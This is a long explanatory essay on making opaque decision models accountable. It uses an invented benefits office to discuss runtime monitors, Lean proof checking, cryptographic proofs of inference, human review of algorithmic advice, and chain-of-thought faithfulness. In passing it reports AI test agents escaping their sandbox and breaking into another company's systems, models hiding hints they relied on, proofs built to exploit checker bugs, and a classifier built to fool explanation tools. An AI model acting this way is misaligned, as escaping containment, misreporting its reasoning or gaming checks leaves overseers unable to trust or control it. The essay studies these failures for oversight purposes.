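People don't need to understand the benefits office's model to know that it cannot refuse a claim by itself, because the office leaves refusals to its published rules and its caseworker. The same would be true of any other model the office bought. Some notation, which is not from the literature and only restates the office's procedure, helps to work out how much else people can know in this way.

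### What the rules settle for any model

Let x be a claim with everything in its file, and let h(x) be the score the model gives it. Let g be the known procedure, which takes the claim and the score and determines what the office does next:

D(x) = g(x, h(x)).

Here D(x) is the office's decision to pay the claim, refuse it, or send it to the caseworker. Anyone can read g, but nobody at the office can follow h.

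Suppose a claimant knows only that the model produces a number from 0 to 100. She can still put every possible score into g and note what the office would do. R(x) is the set of outcomes she ends up with:

R(x) = {g(x, s) : s is any score from 0 to 100}.

If R(x) has only one member, she knows the outcome without knowing anything about h.

| Claims | Members of R(x) | What she knows for any model |
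|---|---|---|
| 5,500 that the rules grant | Pay | The office pays |
| 1,500 that the rules exclude | Refuse | The office refuses |
| 3,000 that the rules leave open | Pay; send to the caseworker | The office refuses nobody without a caseworker |

So the outcome is certain for 7,000 of the 10,000 claims. The outcome of the other 3,000 is uncertain, but none can be refused at this stage. The caseworker may refuse some of them later, and the scores may influence her. We still don't know why one claim scored 71 and another 69, because that depends on h alone.

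The component argument does not apply to the 7,000, because its second premise covers only outcomes that a model determines. Defenders of the component and procedure views therefore disagree only about the 3,000, where the procedure limits the possible outcomes but doesn't determine which one occurs.

A guarantee that holds for any model may be of little use in practice. If the model gave all 3,000 claims a score of 100, the office would still refuse none of them without a caseworker's involvement, but she would have five times as many files and might barely read them. Someone who knew nothing about the model or the caseworker could say only that the office would refuse between 1,500 and 4,500 claims. The procedure also does not protect against wrong payments, since "pay" is in R(x) for every claim the model scores.

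The office can make more outcomes certain by changing g without changing the model. If 400 of the 3,000 claims were for small sums, and the office decided to pay those regardless of their scores, the number of claims with a certain outcome would rise to 7,400. But the office could no longer use the model to catch small claims it ought to refuse.

### Limiting what the model can do

Safety engineers use the same idea when a component they cannot verify controls a machine. A simpler program, called a runtime monitor, checks what is happening while the machine runs. If the check fails, the machine switches to a fallback that the engineers have verified.

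Suppose a neural network drives a shuttle towards a wall at the end of its track. The shuttle's top speed is 10 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second.

1. The engineers calculate the longest distance it needs to stop, which is 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres.
2. The monitor measures the distance to the wall every half second. Between two measurements the shuttle can travel at most 5 metres.
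3. If at least 30 metres remain, the monitor lets the network drive until the next measurement, when at least 25 metres will remain.
4. If fewer than 30 metres remain, the monitor applies the brakes and ignores the network.

If the brakes and sensor work, the shuttle cannot hit the wall, however badly the network drives. The engineers can establish this from arithmetic and a short program.

They could not establish it by testing the network. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an older overview by an AI safety research institute, quotes a warning that engineers cannot feasibly prove that a black box will perform well on every combination of inputs. A form with only 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible combinations of answers. The overview also quotes two specialists in formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. They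 observe that most successful projects apply these methods only to the critical parts of a system, and that one much-cited project applied them to about a tenth of its system. The monitor is one such critical part, and it is small enough to verify.

But the proof covers only what the engineers thought of. MIRI cites John Fox, who wrote in 1993 that such guarantees are only as good as the designers' ability to anticipate hazards, and that they assume nothing in the environment will disrupt the software. If the rails are wet, the shuttle needs more than 25 metres. A bad sensor reading, like the one that contributed to the Lion Air crash, could make the monitor release the brakes when it should apply them.

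The benefits office could add a monitor of its own. In an average month the model scores 250 claims and flags 50 of them. If a new version flagged more than 100 in a month, the office could go back to the old version until someone found out why. This would catch a badly broken update, but it would miss an out-of-date address for a single claimant.

The office also has no fallback that is nearly always safe, whereas the shuttle's engineers can have the shuttle stop. If the office pays whenever it is in doubt, it will waste public money, and if it delays payment, it may leave a family with nothing to live on. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse and defend that choice in public. The rule that only a caseworker can refuse a scored claim already reflects such a choice, because it prioritizes preventing automatic refusals over preventing wrong payments.

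### Checking an answer instead of following the method

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633. Once someone suggests 89 and 97, anyone can check the answer in a minute, regardless of how the person found it. If a process accepts only answers that pass a sound check, the answers it accepts are correct even if they come from an opaque model.

Proof checkers can verify a mathematical proof without any information about how it was found. Lean, the best-known example, is a programming language in which people can write both theorems and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks whether each proof follows from the rules of logic. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof to a certificate in cryptography. A person or an AI may have found it by a process that nobody trusts, but users have to trust only the kernel.

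OpenAI has given this method its largest public trial so far. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with claimed progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

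Only about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, whereas Quartz (2026) reported that all ten results OpenAI announced in August had complete Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones, and worries about the majority that Lean has not checked. The three withdrawals do not give an error rate, because nobody had checked all the rest.

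A mathematician who wants to know whether a formalised theorem is true hardly needs to trust the model. For the other theorems, she has to read the manuscript herself, trust someone who has, or take OpenAI's word. Outsiders can so far rely on only some of the opaque model's results, and the difference lies in the procedure around the model.

In October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians could not check the proof, however easy that might have been, and had to rely on OpenAI and the committee.

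### A verified theorem in an unverified paper

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to check that the statement means what people take it to mean, and that it matches the written paper.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates the second problem with a simple theorem: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The paper gives a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When a user asked a chatbot to put this proof into Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean verified the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

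Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about these equations and published a Lean proof along with the paper. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, but the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five and so proves less. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper's proof is correct, but they argue that the Lean proof cannot settle the question. They also argue that no program could guarantee a faithful translation in general, because resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which computers cannot solve.

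The mismatch probably does not affect the theorem. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers can rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, but they still need an expert to check the paper's argument if they want to learn from it.

A reliable check might confirm that the law required a claim to be refused, but not confirm anything in the letter the claimant received.

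### A checker with faults of its own

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict ways to check a proof. The simplest is to look for two blue ticks in the editor, which mean that the kernel has accepted the proof. But the ticks can appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof is unfinished. A user can detect this by listing every axiom the theorem depends on.

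The strictest method is for proofs whose author may be trying to cheat, a category in which Lean's developers include unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The user first writes the theorem in a file that the author cannot change. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in a sealed environment, exports it, runs the kernel on it, and confirms that it proves exactly the theorem in the file. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the sealed environment and her own statement of the theorem.

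In July 2026 one of these assumptions failed. Ramana Kumar discovered that a malicious program could make the official kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Comparator did not prevent this, according to the release notes for the fix (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). The error was in the kernel's code rather than in Lean's logic.

A second checker offers some protection. Lean (2026) hosts kernels by other developers because a disagreement between two independent kernels can reveal a bug that neither would catch alone. One of these kernels, nanoda, did not have the bug that Kumar found. But *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* recounts that a proof exploiting that bug also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because nanoda had a different bug that the proof also exploited.

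When a process relies on several checks, how often errors get past all of them depends on how the errors arise. Suppose two checkers each accept one faulty proof in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. If faulty proofs arise by accident, only about one in a million will pass both. That estimate no longer holds if someone, or a model trained to get proofs accepted, searches for the rare faulty proof that passes both, even if the checkers were designed independently.

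A simpler version of this problem arises at the benefits office if the caseworker relies on the same database as the model. She sees the same out-of-date address, so her agreement with the model looks like confirmation even though her check was not independent.

The office cannot use a proof checker on the scores, because no certificate exists to show that a claim deserves 74 points. It could use one on its routing program, to check a proof that no score leads directly to a refusal. If the model also had to note what needs checking, as under Drexler's pattern, a simple program could reject any flag whose alleged discrepancy did not exist.

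Claimants could then see the alleged discrepancy and dispute it, but the model's choices would still not be transparent. If 900 of the 3,000 files contained a discrepancy and the model flagged 600 of them, the program could confirm all 600 flags without revealing why the model had not flagged the other 300. Every flag would be correct even if the model had skipped those 300 because the claimants were young.

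### Elections that do not depend on software

Election officials need to know that a count is right even if the counting machine is faulty or someone has tampered with it. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, call a system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. They argue that officials should prefer such systems and avoid software-dependent ones.

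Rivest and Wack give optical scanning as one example. Voters mark paper ballots, a scanner counts them, and officials keep the paper. If the scanner gives the wrong total, the ballots still show how people voted.

Someone has to look at the paper, however. A risk-limiting audit makes this affordable:

1. Officials announce the scanner's result and lock the ballots away.
2. They draw some ballots at random, and people read them by eye.
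3. If the sample is strong enough evidence that the announced winner really won, they stop.
4. If it isn't, they draw more ballots. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand, and the hand count replaces the scanner's result.

If an audit has a risk limit of 5 per cent, a wrong result has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing it. This is true whatever the scanner's software does, because the ballots and the possibility of a full hand count do not depend on the software.

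The audit depends on paper ballots that voters have marked themselves, or at least read, and that officials keep safe until the audit is over. If a machine prints the ballots and few voters read them, the paper may repeat the machine's mistake. Software independence requires only that people can detect a wrong result. If some of the paper is missing, officials may discover that the result is unreliable and still be unable to say who won.

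The benefits office has an equivalent of the ballot for the model's inputs but not for its scores, because no document records what a claimant should have scored. If a claimant wrote her new address on the claim form and the office kept the form, somebody could compare it with the database and find the error. There are only 600 flagged claims, so the office could check them all. It would then know that the facts behind each high score were those the claimant had given, but not whether the model had weighed them sensibly.

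### Proof that everyone got the same model

Claimants may also want to know that the office scored them all with the same model. Kroll and colleagues proposed cryptographic proofs for this purpose, as part of what they call procedural regularity. Such proofs are useful mainly when the vendor refuses to disclose the model. Otherwise, as *zkComposer* (2026) points out, people could rerun the calculation and compare the results.

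The first ingredient is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The vendor puts the model's file and a long random number through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, and the office publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly recover the model from it, and the vendor cannot feasibly find a different model that gives the same string. The second ingredient is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Together they work as follows:

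1. The office publishes the commitment, c, before it receives any claims.
2. When claim x arrives, the vendor's computer calculates a score, s.
3. The computer also produces a proof that the model committed to in c gives score s to claim x.
4. The claimant, or an expert acting for her, runs a checking program on c, x, s and the proof.

The checking program does not need access to the model. The vendor could not feasibly have produced a proof that passes if it had used a different model for this claimant.

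Everyone also has to see the same commitment. If the office sent each claimant a different string, it could use a different model for each of them, and every proof would still pass. So the office has to publish one string where journalists and rival vendors can see it too, and publish a new one whenever the vendor retrains the model.

Proofs for large models still take a lot of computing time. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives a time of 2.2 seconds per image for an older image-recognition network with one proof system, and 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a language model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, a proof for a 300-token letter would take twelve and a half hours. Engineers have to convert a neural network into a form suited to proofs, which often makes the calculation 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, according to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025). *Beyond Training*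 (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold the method as a product, and judged the extra cost for the most advanced models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

Developers are trying several ways to make cryptographic proofs of inference faster. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each layer of a language model separately and links the proofs, so many computers can share the work. An auditor can save time by checking only the most important layers, but the full guarantee requires checking all of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method. For one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, an established system took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. With the faster method, checking took about 12 milliseconds. The paper adds that these proofs are larger and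 include some of the model's weights, which a secretive vendor may not accept.

Such slow proofs would be a serious obstacle for a chatbot, whose users expect an answer within seconds. The delay matters much less for the benefits office, which takes days to process a claim and needs only one number for each. Even with the 7-billion-parameter model and the slower system, proofs for all 3,000 claims would occupy one such machine for about two weeks a year, assuming one run per file. A typical scoring model is far smaller. The office could also avoid the cryptography if the vendor let a court-appointed expert recompute the scores in confidence.

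A proof of this kind would satisfy a claimant who suspects that the office used a harsher model on her. It would not help the claimant with the out-of-date address, because the committed model did give her file a 74 and her proof would pass.

### When a model affects more than its score

All of this assumes that the model affects the outcome only through its declared output, h(x). The assumption is easy to overlook because the formula D(x) = g(x, h(x)) shows no other way for the model to affect the outcome. If a system can change the file as well as score it, the rules may be applied to a different x from the one the claimant submitted.

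In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026). OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, both published reports on the incident in August. Someone who looked only at the answers the agents were supposed to submit would have missed the most important effects of the agents' actions.

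The incident is evidence that people who deploy agents cannot take the assumption for granted, even at a company with great expertise. It is not evidence that a scoring model will do anything similar, because the agents could run programs and take many steps toward a goal, while the benefits model reads a file and returns a number. Proof checking raises the same concern on a smaller scale. The Lean Language Reference warns that code in a Lean project can do anything on the user's computer while Lean builds the proof, and that any check after a successful attack means little. This is why comparator builds proofs in a sealed environment.

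Suppose the benefits office replaced its model with an agent that could update records, order documents and write to claimants. If the agent could change the income in a file, it could move a claim from the group that the rules grant to the group that they exclude. R(x) would then have two members even for the 7,000 claims whose outcomes are now certain, although the published text of g would be the same. The promise that nobody loses a scored claim without a caseworker would no longer protect everyone, because the agent could cause a refusal under the published rules.

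The office could restore most of its guarantees by giving the agent a read-only copy of each file and having a separate program carry out actions, limited to a short list. The office would have to verify that program and the barrier around the agent, as the shuttle's engineers verify the monitor. Many good test results could not replace this verification, because testing a model's inputs and outputs cannot rule out hidden behaviour that someone has planted in it.

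## Whether the reasons given are the reasons that decided the case

The letter refusing the claim cites a missing payslip and doubts about where the claimant lives. Suppose the file supports both points, and the caseworker believes they are why she refused. She also knew before she opened the file that the model had flagged it, and this may have made her suspicious of a gap she would have overlooked in another claim. The letter would then give true reasons but omit the flag, which helped decide the case.

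People who think a justification need not match the cause of a decision can accept this. But the office relies on the caseworker to catch the model's mistakes, and her letters are its main evidence that she does. If the flag sways her without her noticing, her letters may look the same as if she had judged each file independently.

### What the law expects of human reviewers

Legislators often respond to opaque models by requiring a person to review their output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that do this. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

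Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without reading it. Discretion helps only if people know when to depart from the model, and most of the studies Green cites found that they are bad at judging this. London police officers judged the matches of a live face-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, so more people stayed in jail before trial.

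None of the policies that require meaningful input defines it, but they suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the model, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Some experiments found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, although understanding the model seems especially useful to a reviewer who has to give reasons. One experiment found this effect even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

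Advice can also change what people pay attention to. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, and Green says people do this without realising it. A judge could therefore write an honest opinion about a defendant's criminal record and never mention the score that made the record seem more important.

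### How people use advice

People do not defer to algorithms automatically, however. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to assess a teacher whose predicted performance conflicted with other evidence. Participants who read that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who read that it came from a human expert. In another experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

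Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it when they repeated the study with civil servants shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more careful, or the effect may be weaker among professionals. Where it does occur, a reader cannot detect it from a single letter. An official can treat the prediction as strong evidence when she already agrees with it and as only a guide when she doesn't, and either reason will seem respectable.

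For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in 2023 to choose an applicant for a mock job or loan from each of 12 pairs. About a third chose without advice. Another third had advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "fair" model that used neither. Everyone with advice could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

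The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, but even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. This weak influence still changed the pattern of their choices. They favoured women without advice, neither sex with the fair model, and men with the discriminatory model. Beforehand, they had rated gender the least important of the six characteristics they would see. Many could therefore have said in good faith that gender hardly mattered to them, which would have hidden the effect of the advice. The study is less informative about real hiring, because participants saw only short profiles and their choices determined only small payments.

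Other evidence is more favourable to human review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters made AI recommendations fairer by reviewing them. On a scale where a higher score means more equal outcomes for men and women, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, while the recruiters' selections from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without AI scored slightly higher, at 0.813, and the fairest selections came from recruiters who searched by hand after looking at the recommendations.

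*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the system show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know the correct score. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with county records. The caseworker at the benefits office has little to compare the model's output with, since she mostly reads the same file that the model uses.

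Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that people rely too heavily on automated advice when tasks are complex and time is short, and less heavily when they expect to answer for their decisions. These conditions help explain why the results vary so much, and an employer controls many of them.

### When the employer rewards agreement

A reviewer may also think the model is wrong and follow it anyway. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need rehabilitation in a nursing home. The tool predicted a discharge date by comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of 6 million patients. The health news site STAT found that the company set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the predicted number of days, and later within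 1 per cent (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024).

If the tool predicts a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. *Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, describes the 1 per cent as an overall target, so a case manager could perhaps have kept one patient longer if she sent others home early. Across 100 such patients, she would have had 20 extra days to share out. According to the entry, employees faced dismissal if they did not keep almost exactly to the predictions.

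In *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*, Kelly quotes UnitedHealth's reply that the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage decisions. This could be literally true, since a person may have signed every refusal. But if STAT's account is right, the staff had a reason unrelated to the patient for agreeing with the tool, and a refusal letter would be very unlikely to mention that reason.

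Patients' families have sued UnitedHealth, and the surviving claims concern whether it kept a promise in its insurance terms that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over many documents, including performance reviews and pay records for its care coordinators and medical directors, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. These reviews and pay records may be better evidence of why coverage was refused than the refusal letters, because they could reveal whether the company penalised staff for disagreeing with the tool. The allegations remained unproven in May, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling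 Order* (2026) set new deadlines for gathering evidence.

*The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, by the Oxford law professor Cofone, cites two figures from the lawsuit. Patients won roughly nine in ten of the appeals they brought, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. Cofone concludes that the system was producing errors on a large scale. The figures make this plausible but don't establish it, because the few patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest. Cofone also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company introduced the tool. That is better evidence that the tool, or the pressure to follow it, changed decisions, although the company may have changed other policies at the same time.

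### "Because the algorithm said so"

*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) recounts how Dutch tax officials used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. People who challenged the system learned that officials could not see the algorithm's inputs. Officials reportedly justified decisions by saying "because the algorithm said so". Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and the authorities took thousands of children into foster care. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

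Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a procedure much like the one in the invented office. Officials reviewed high-scoring claims by hand, but the system did not show why a claim had scored high. The algorithm was only part of the problem, because officials also read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over minor mistakes.

"Because the algorithm said so" doesn't help a parent correct an error, but it may accurately describe what decided the case. The benefits office forbids its caseworker to cite the score, so she has to look for grounds in the file. This protects claimants if she pays whenever she finds none. But the rule also means that if she refuses a claim because of its score, the letter won't show that.

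Busuioc and colleagues worry about a broader change of this kind, in which explanations replace disclosure. When an institution releases its records, outsiders can judge what happened, but when it only explains itself, it chooses what to tell them and they cannot check its account. On this view, the claimant needs a better letter and also the log showing her score and its inputs.

### Blaming the nearest person

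In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person who operates an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

Green draws on Elish's work and gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after a false face-recognition match. The companies that produced the system blamed the investigators. The police chief also said the technology had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the chief and the vendors had given them a system with that record.

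Written reasons can make it easier to shift blame onto the caseworker. If the tribunal finds a refusal unreasonable, it will have a letter with her signature and no mention of the score, the vendor or the manager who gave her 600 files. She is partly to blame, because she could have rung the claimant about the address. But correcting only her would not stop the model from flagging the same claimant again.

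### What a refusal rate of 40 per cent shows

The caseworker refuses only 240 of the 600 flagged claims. Some official guidance treats this kind of disagreement with the flags as a sign that human review is real. Whether the review is real also matters in law, because the European Union's highest court held in SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely on it heavily.

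But a flag means that a claim should be checked, not that it should be refused, and a refusal rate of 40 per cent could result from very different ways of working. The caseworker might judge every file on its merits. Or, if 240 of the claims scored above 85, she might refuse exactly those and then find a reason in each file to put in the letter. The office could check for this by breaking down her refusals by score. Even a perfect match would not prove that she was deferring to the model, because a good model and a careful caseworker would also tend to agree.

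The rate also doesn't show whether she refuses the right claims. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can call a reviewer's decision biased without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, the company that built a system and the employer that uses it may disagree about what a fair outcome is. The benefits office has an easier task because the law defines who qualifies. It could have a second caseworker decide a sample of the files without seeing the first decisions.

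### Explanations from a second program

An office can also get reasons from software. If a model outputs only a number, a separate program can produce a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that it works out after the model has made its prediction. Gaudeul and colleagues used a popular method called LIME, which would work roughly like this for the claimant who scored 74:

1. The program makes many altered copies of her file, changing the address in some and the income in others.
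2. It runs every copy through the model and records the scores.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble her real file.
4. It fits a simple formula to the results, in which each feature adds or subtracts points.

Suppose the formula attributes nine points to the mismatched address, which implies the claimant would have scored 65 without it. If rerunning the model with the correct address gives 66, the explanation was nearly right. But it explains only the score, not why the caseworker then refused the claim.

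The method's weak point is that some altered copies will describe people who could not exist, and the model may treat them quite differently from real claimants. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier built to exploit this weakness (SHAP is another common explanation method). The classifier used race to judge real people but switched to a harmless feature when it detected an altered copy, so the explanations pointed to the harmless feature. A vendor would have to cheat deliberately to do this, so the result is no reason to reject every such explanation. However, an office cannot rely on these explanations to expose a vendor it has reason to distrust.

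### Reasons a model writes before it answers

Some language models write a chain of thought, text that works through a problem before the answer. Because the model can use this text when it produces the answer, the text might show what determined the answer better than an explanation that another program adds later.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models report what decided their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably made the difference, and a complete account of the reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

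Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Anthropic's researchers then trained a model further by rewarding correct answers on difficult tasks. It mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most versions they mentioned the hint in under 2 per cent of cases.

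These results concern hints that a model can use without writing anything down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a task is too difficult to solve in one pass, a model has to write out intermediate steps and use them later, so someone who reads the text has a chance of noticing a plan to cheat. Monitorability is how well readers can detect plans like this.

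Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. If developers train a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning, the text may look better while the behaviour stays the same. Training that rewards only results may also gradually make the text unreadable to people. They therefore ask developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. An office that had tested an earlier model's written reasons would have to test a newer model's reasons before switching to it.

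Checking a benefits claim is probably more like the hint experiment than like a long calculation. A capable model might decide most claims without needing to write out the steps. If so, its written reasons would be least reliable on routine cases, which are the ones an office is most likely to give it.

### Tracing causes inside the model

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of itself with what happens inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built an approximate copy of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of features, which are patterns of activity that people can often interpret. They used the copy to trace which features led to an answer, then altered those features in the original model to see whether the answer changed. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered Austin.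 It answered Sacramento after the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, as children learn at school. Inside the model, one path had estimated the size of the sum while another had worked out the last digit. The model's description was a good justification for the answer, 95, but a false account of how it had reached it.

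This kind of work makes the component less opaque, at least to specialists with full access to it, and weakens the component argument's premise that nobody can follow the model, though so far only slightly. The researchers got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The benefits office could not try the method unless the vendor gave someone access, and a language model's features might have no counterpart in a model that scores claims.

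### Testing a stated reason

Lindsey and colleagues changed a suspected cause to see whether the answer changed, and an office can test a stated reason in a similar way. If a letter cites a missing payslip, the office can add one to a copy of the file, change nothing else and see whether the decision changes. This is easy with a model but harder with a caseworker, who may remember the claim. A colleague could decide the altered copy instead, but she might also have decided the original differently.

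A reason can fail this test and still be genuine. Suppose the claimant had no payslip and had savings above the legal limit. The office would refuse her for either problem alone, so removing one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. The office also has to test the decision with both removed.

The office also needs to test for influences that the letter leaves out. It could take 200 flagged files and remove the flag from 100 of them, chosen at random, then mix those 100 with files that the model had not flagged before giving them all to the caseworker. Suppose she refused 40 of the 100 files that kept the flag and 25 of the 100 that lost it. The best estimate would be that the flag accounted for 15 of the 40 refusals, even if every letter cited something true. With so few files, the real difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 percentage points, so the office would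 need a larger sample to draw firm conclusions.

The rate at which a caseworker overrides the model is informative only if the office also knows when she should override it. Suppose 60 of 100 flagged claims are sound. A careful caseworker might pay exactly those 60. A careless one who paid 60 at random would, on average, refuse 24 sound claims and pay 24 unsound ones. Both would pay 60 per cent of the flagged claims. The office could tell them apart by including some files for which it already knows the right answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and says that overriding it should not harm a reviewer's career. It also cites a finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice, so an office would need to repeat such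 tests from time to time.

These tests show how often a reviewer's reasons are incomplete, but not which letters are affected. If the flag accounted for 15 of the 40 refusals, the claimant with the out-of-date address still could not tell whether hers was one of the 15. The office could correct her file and give it to another caseworker who does not know that the model flagged it.

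## Who must answer for the decision, and what courts have made them explain

The claimant with the out-of-date address needs someone to hold to account for the refusal, but that person need not be able to explain the model. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

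In the benefits office, the actor could be the caseworker, her manager or the office as a whole, and the forum could be the tribunal, a court or the city council. The actor must explain its own conduct, such as why it bought the model, how it tested the model and why it set the threshold at 70. It can do this without knowing how the model turns a file into a score. The model cannot be the actor, because it cannot justify what it did and loses nothing if a tribunal criticises it.

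Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency. An office that publishes information is accountable only if a forum examines that information and can respond to it. A judge could hold the office to account by questioning its managers in a closed hearing, even though the public would learn little. But a forum can't ask about something it doesn't know exists, so the tribunal can hold the benefits office to account for the caseworker's letter but not for the flag.

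Bovens also discusses the problem of many hands, which arises when so many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it. Here the vendor trained the model, a manager chose the threshold, someone failed to update the address and the caseworker signed the letter. A forum could hold each of them to account for their own part, but would need very good records. It could instead hold the whole office to account and let it work out who did what. That is better for the claimant, who only needs to know which office refused her.

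### Whether learning machines leave a gap in responsibility

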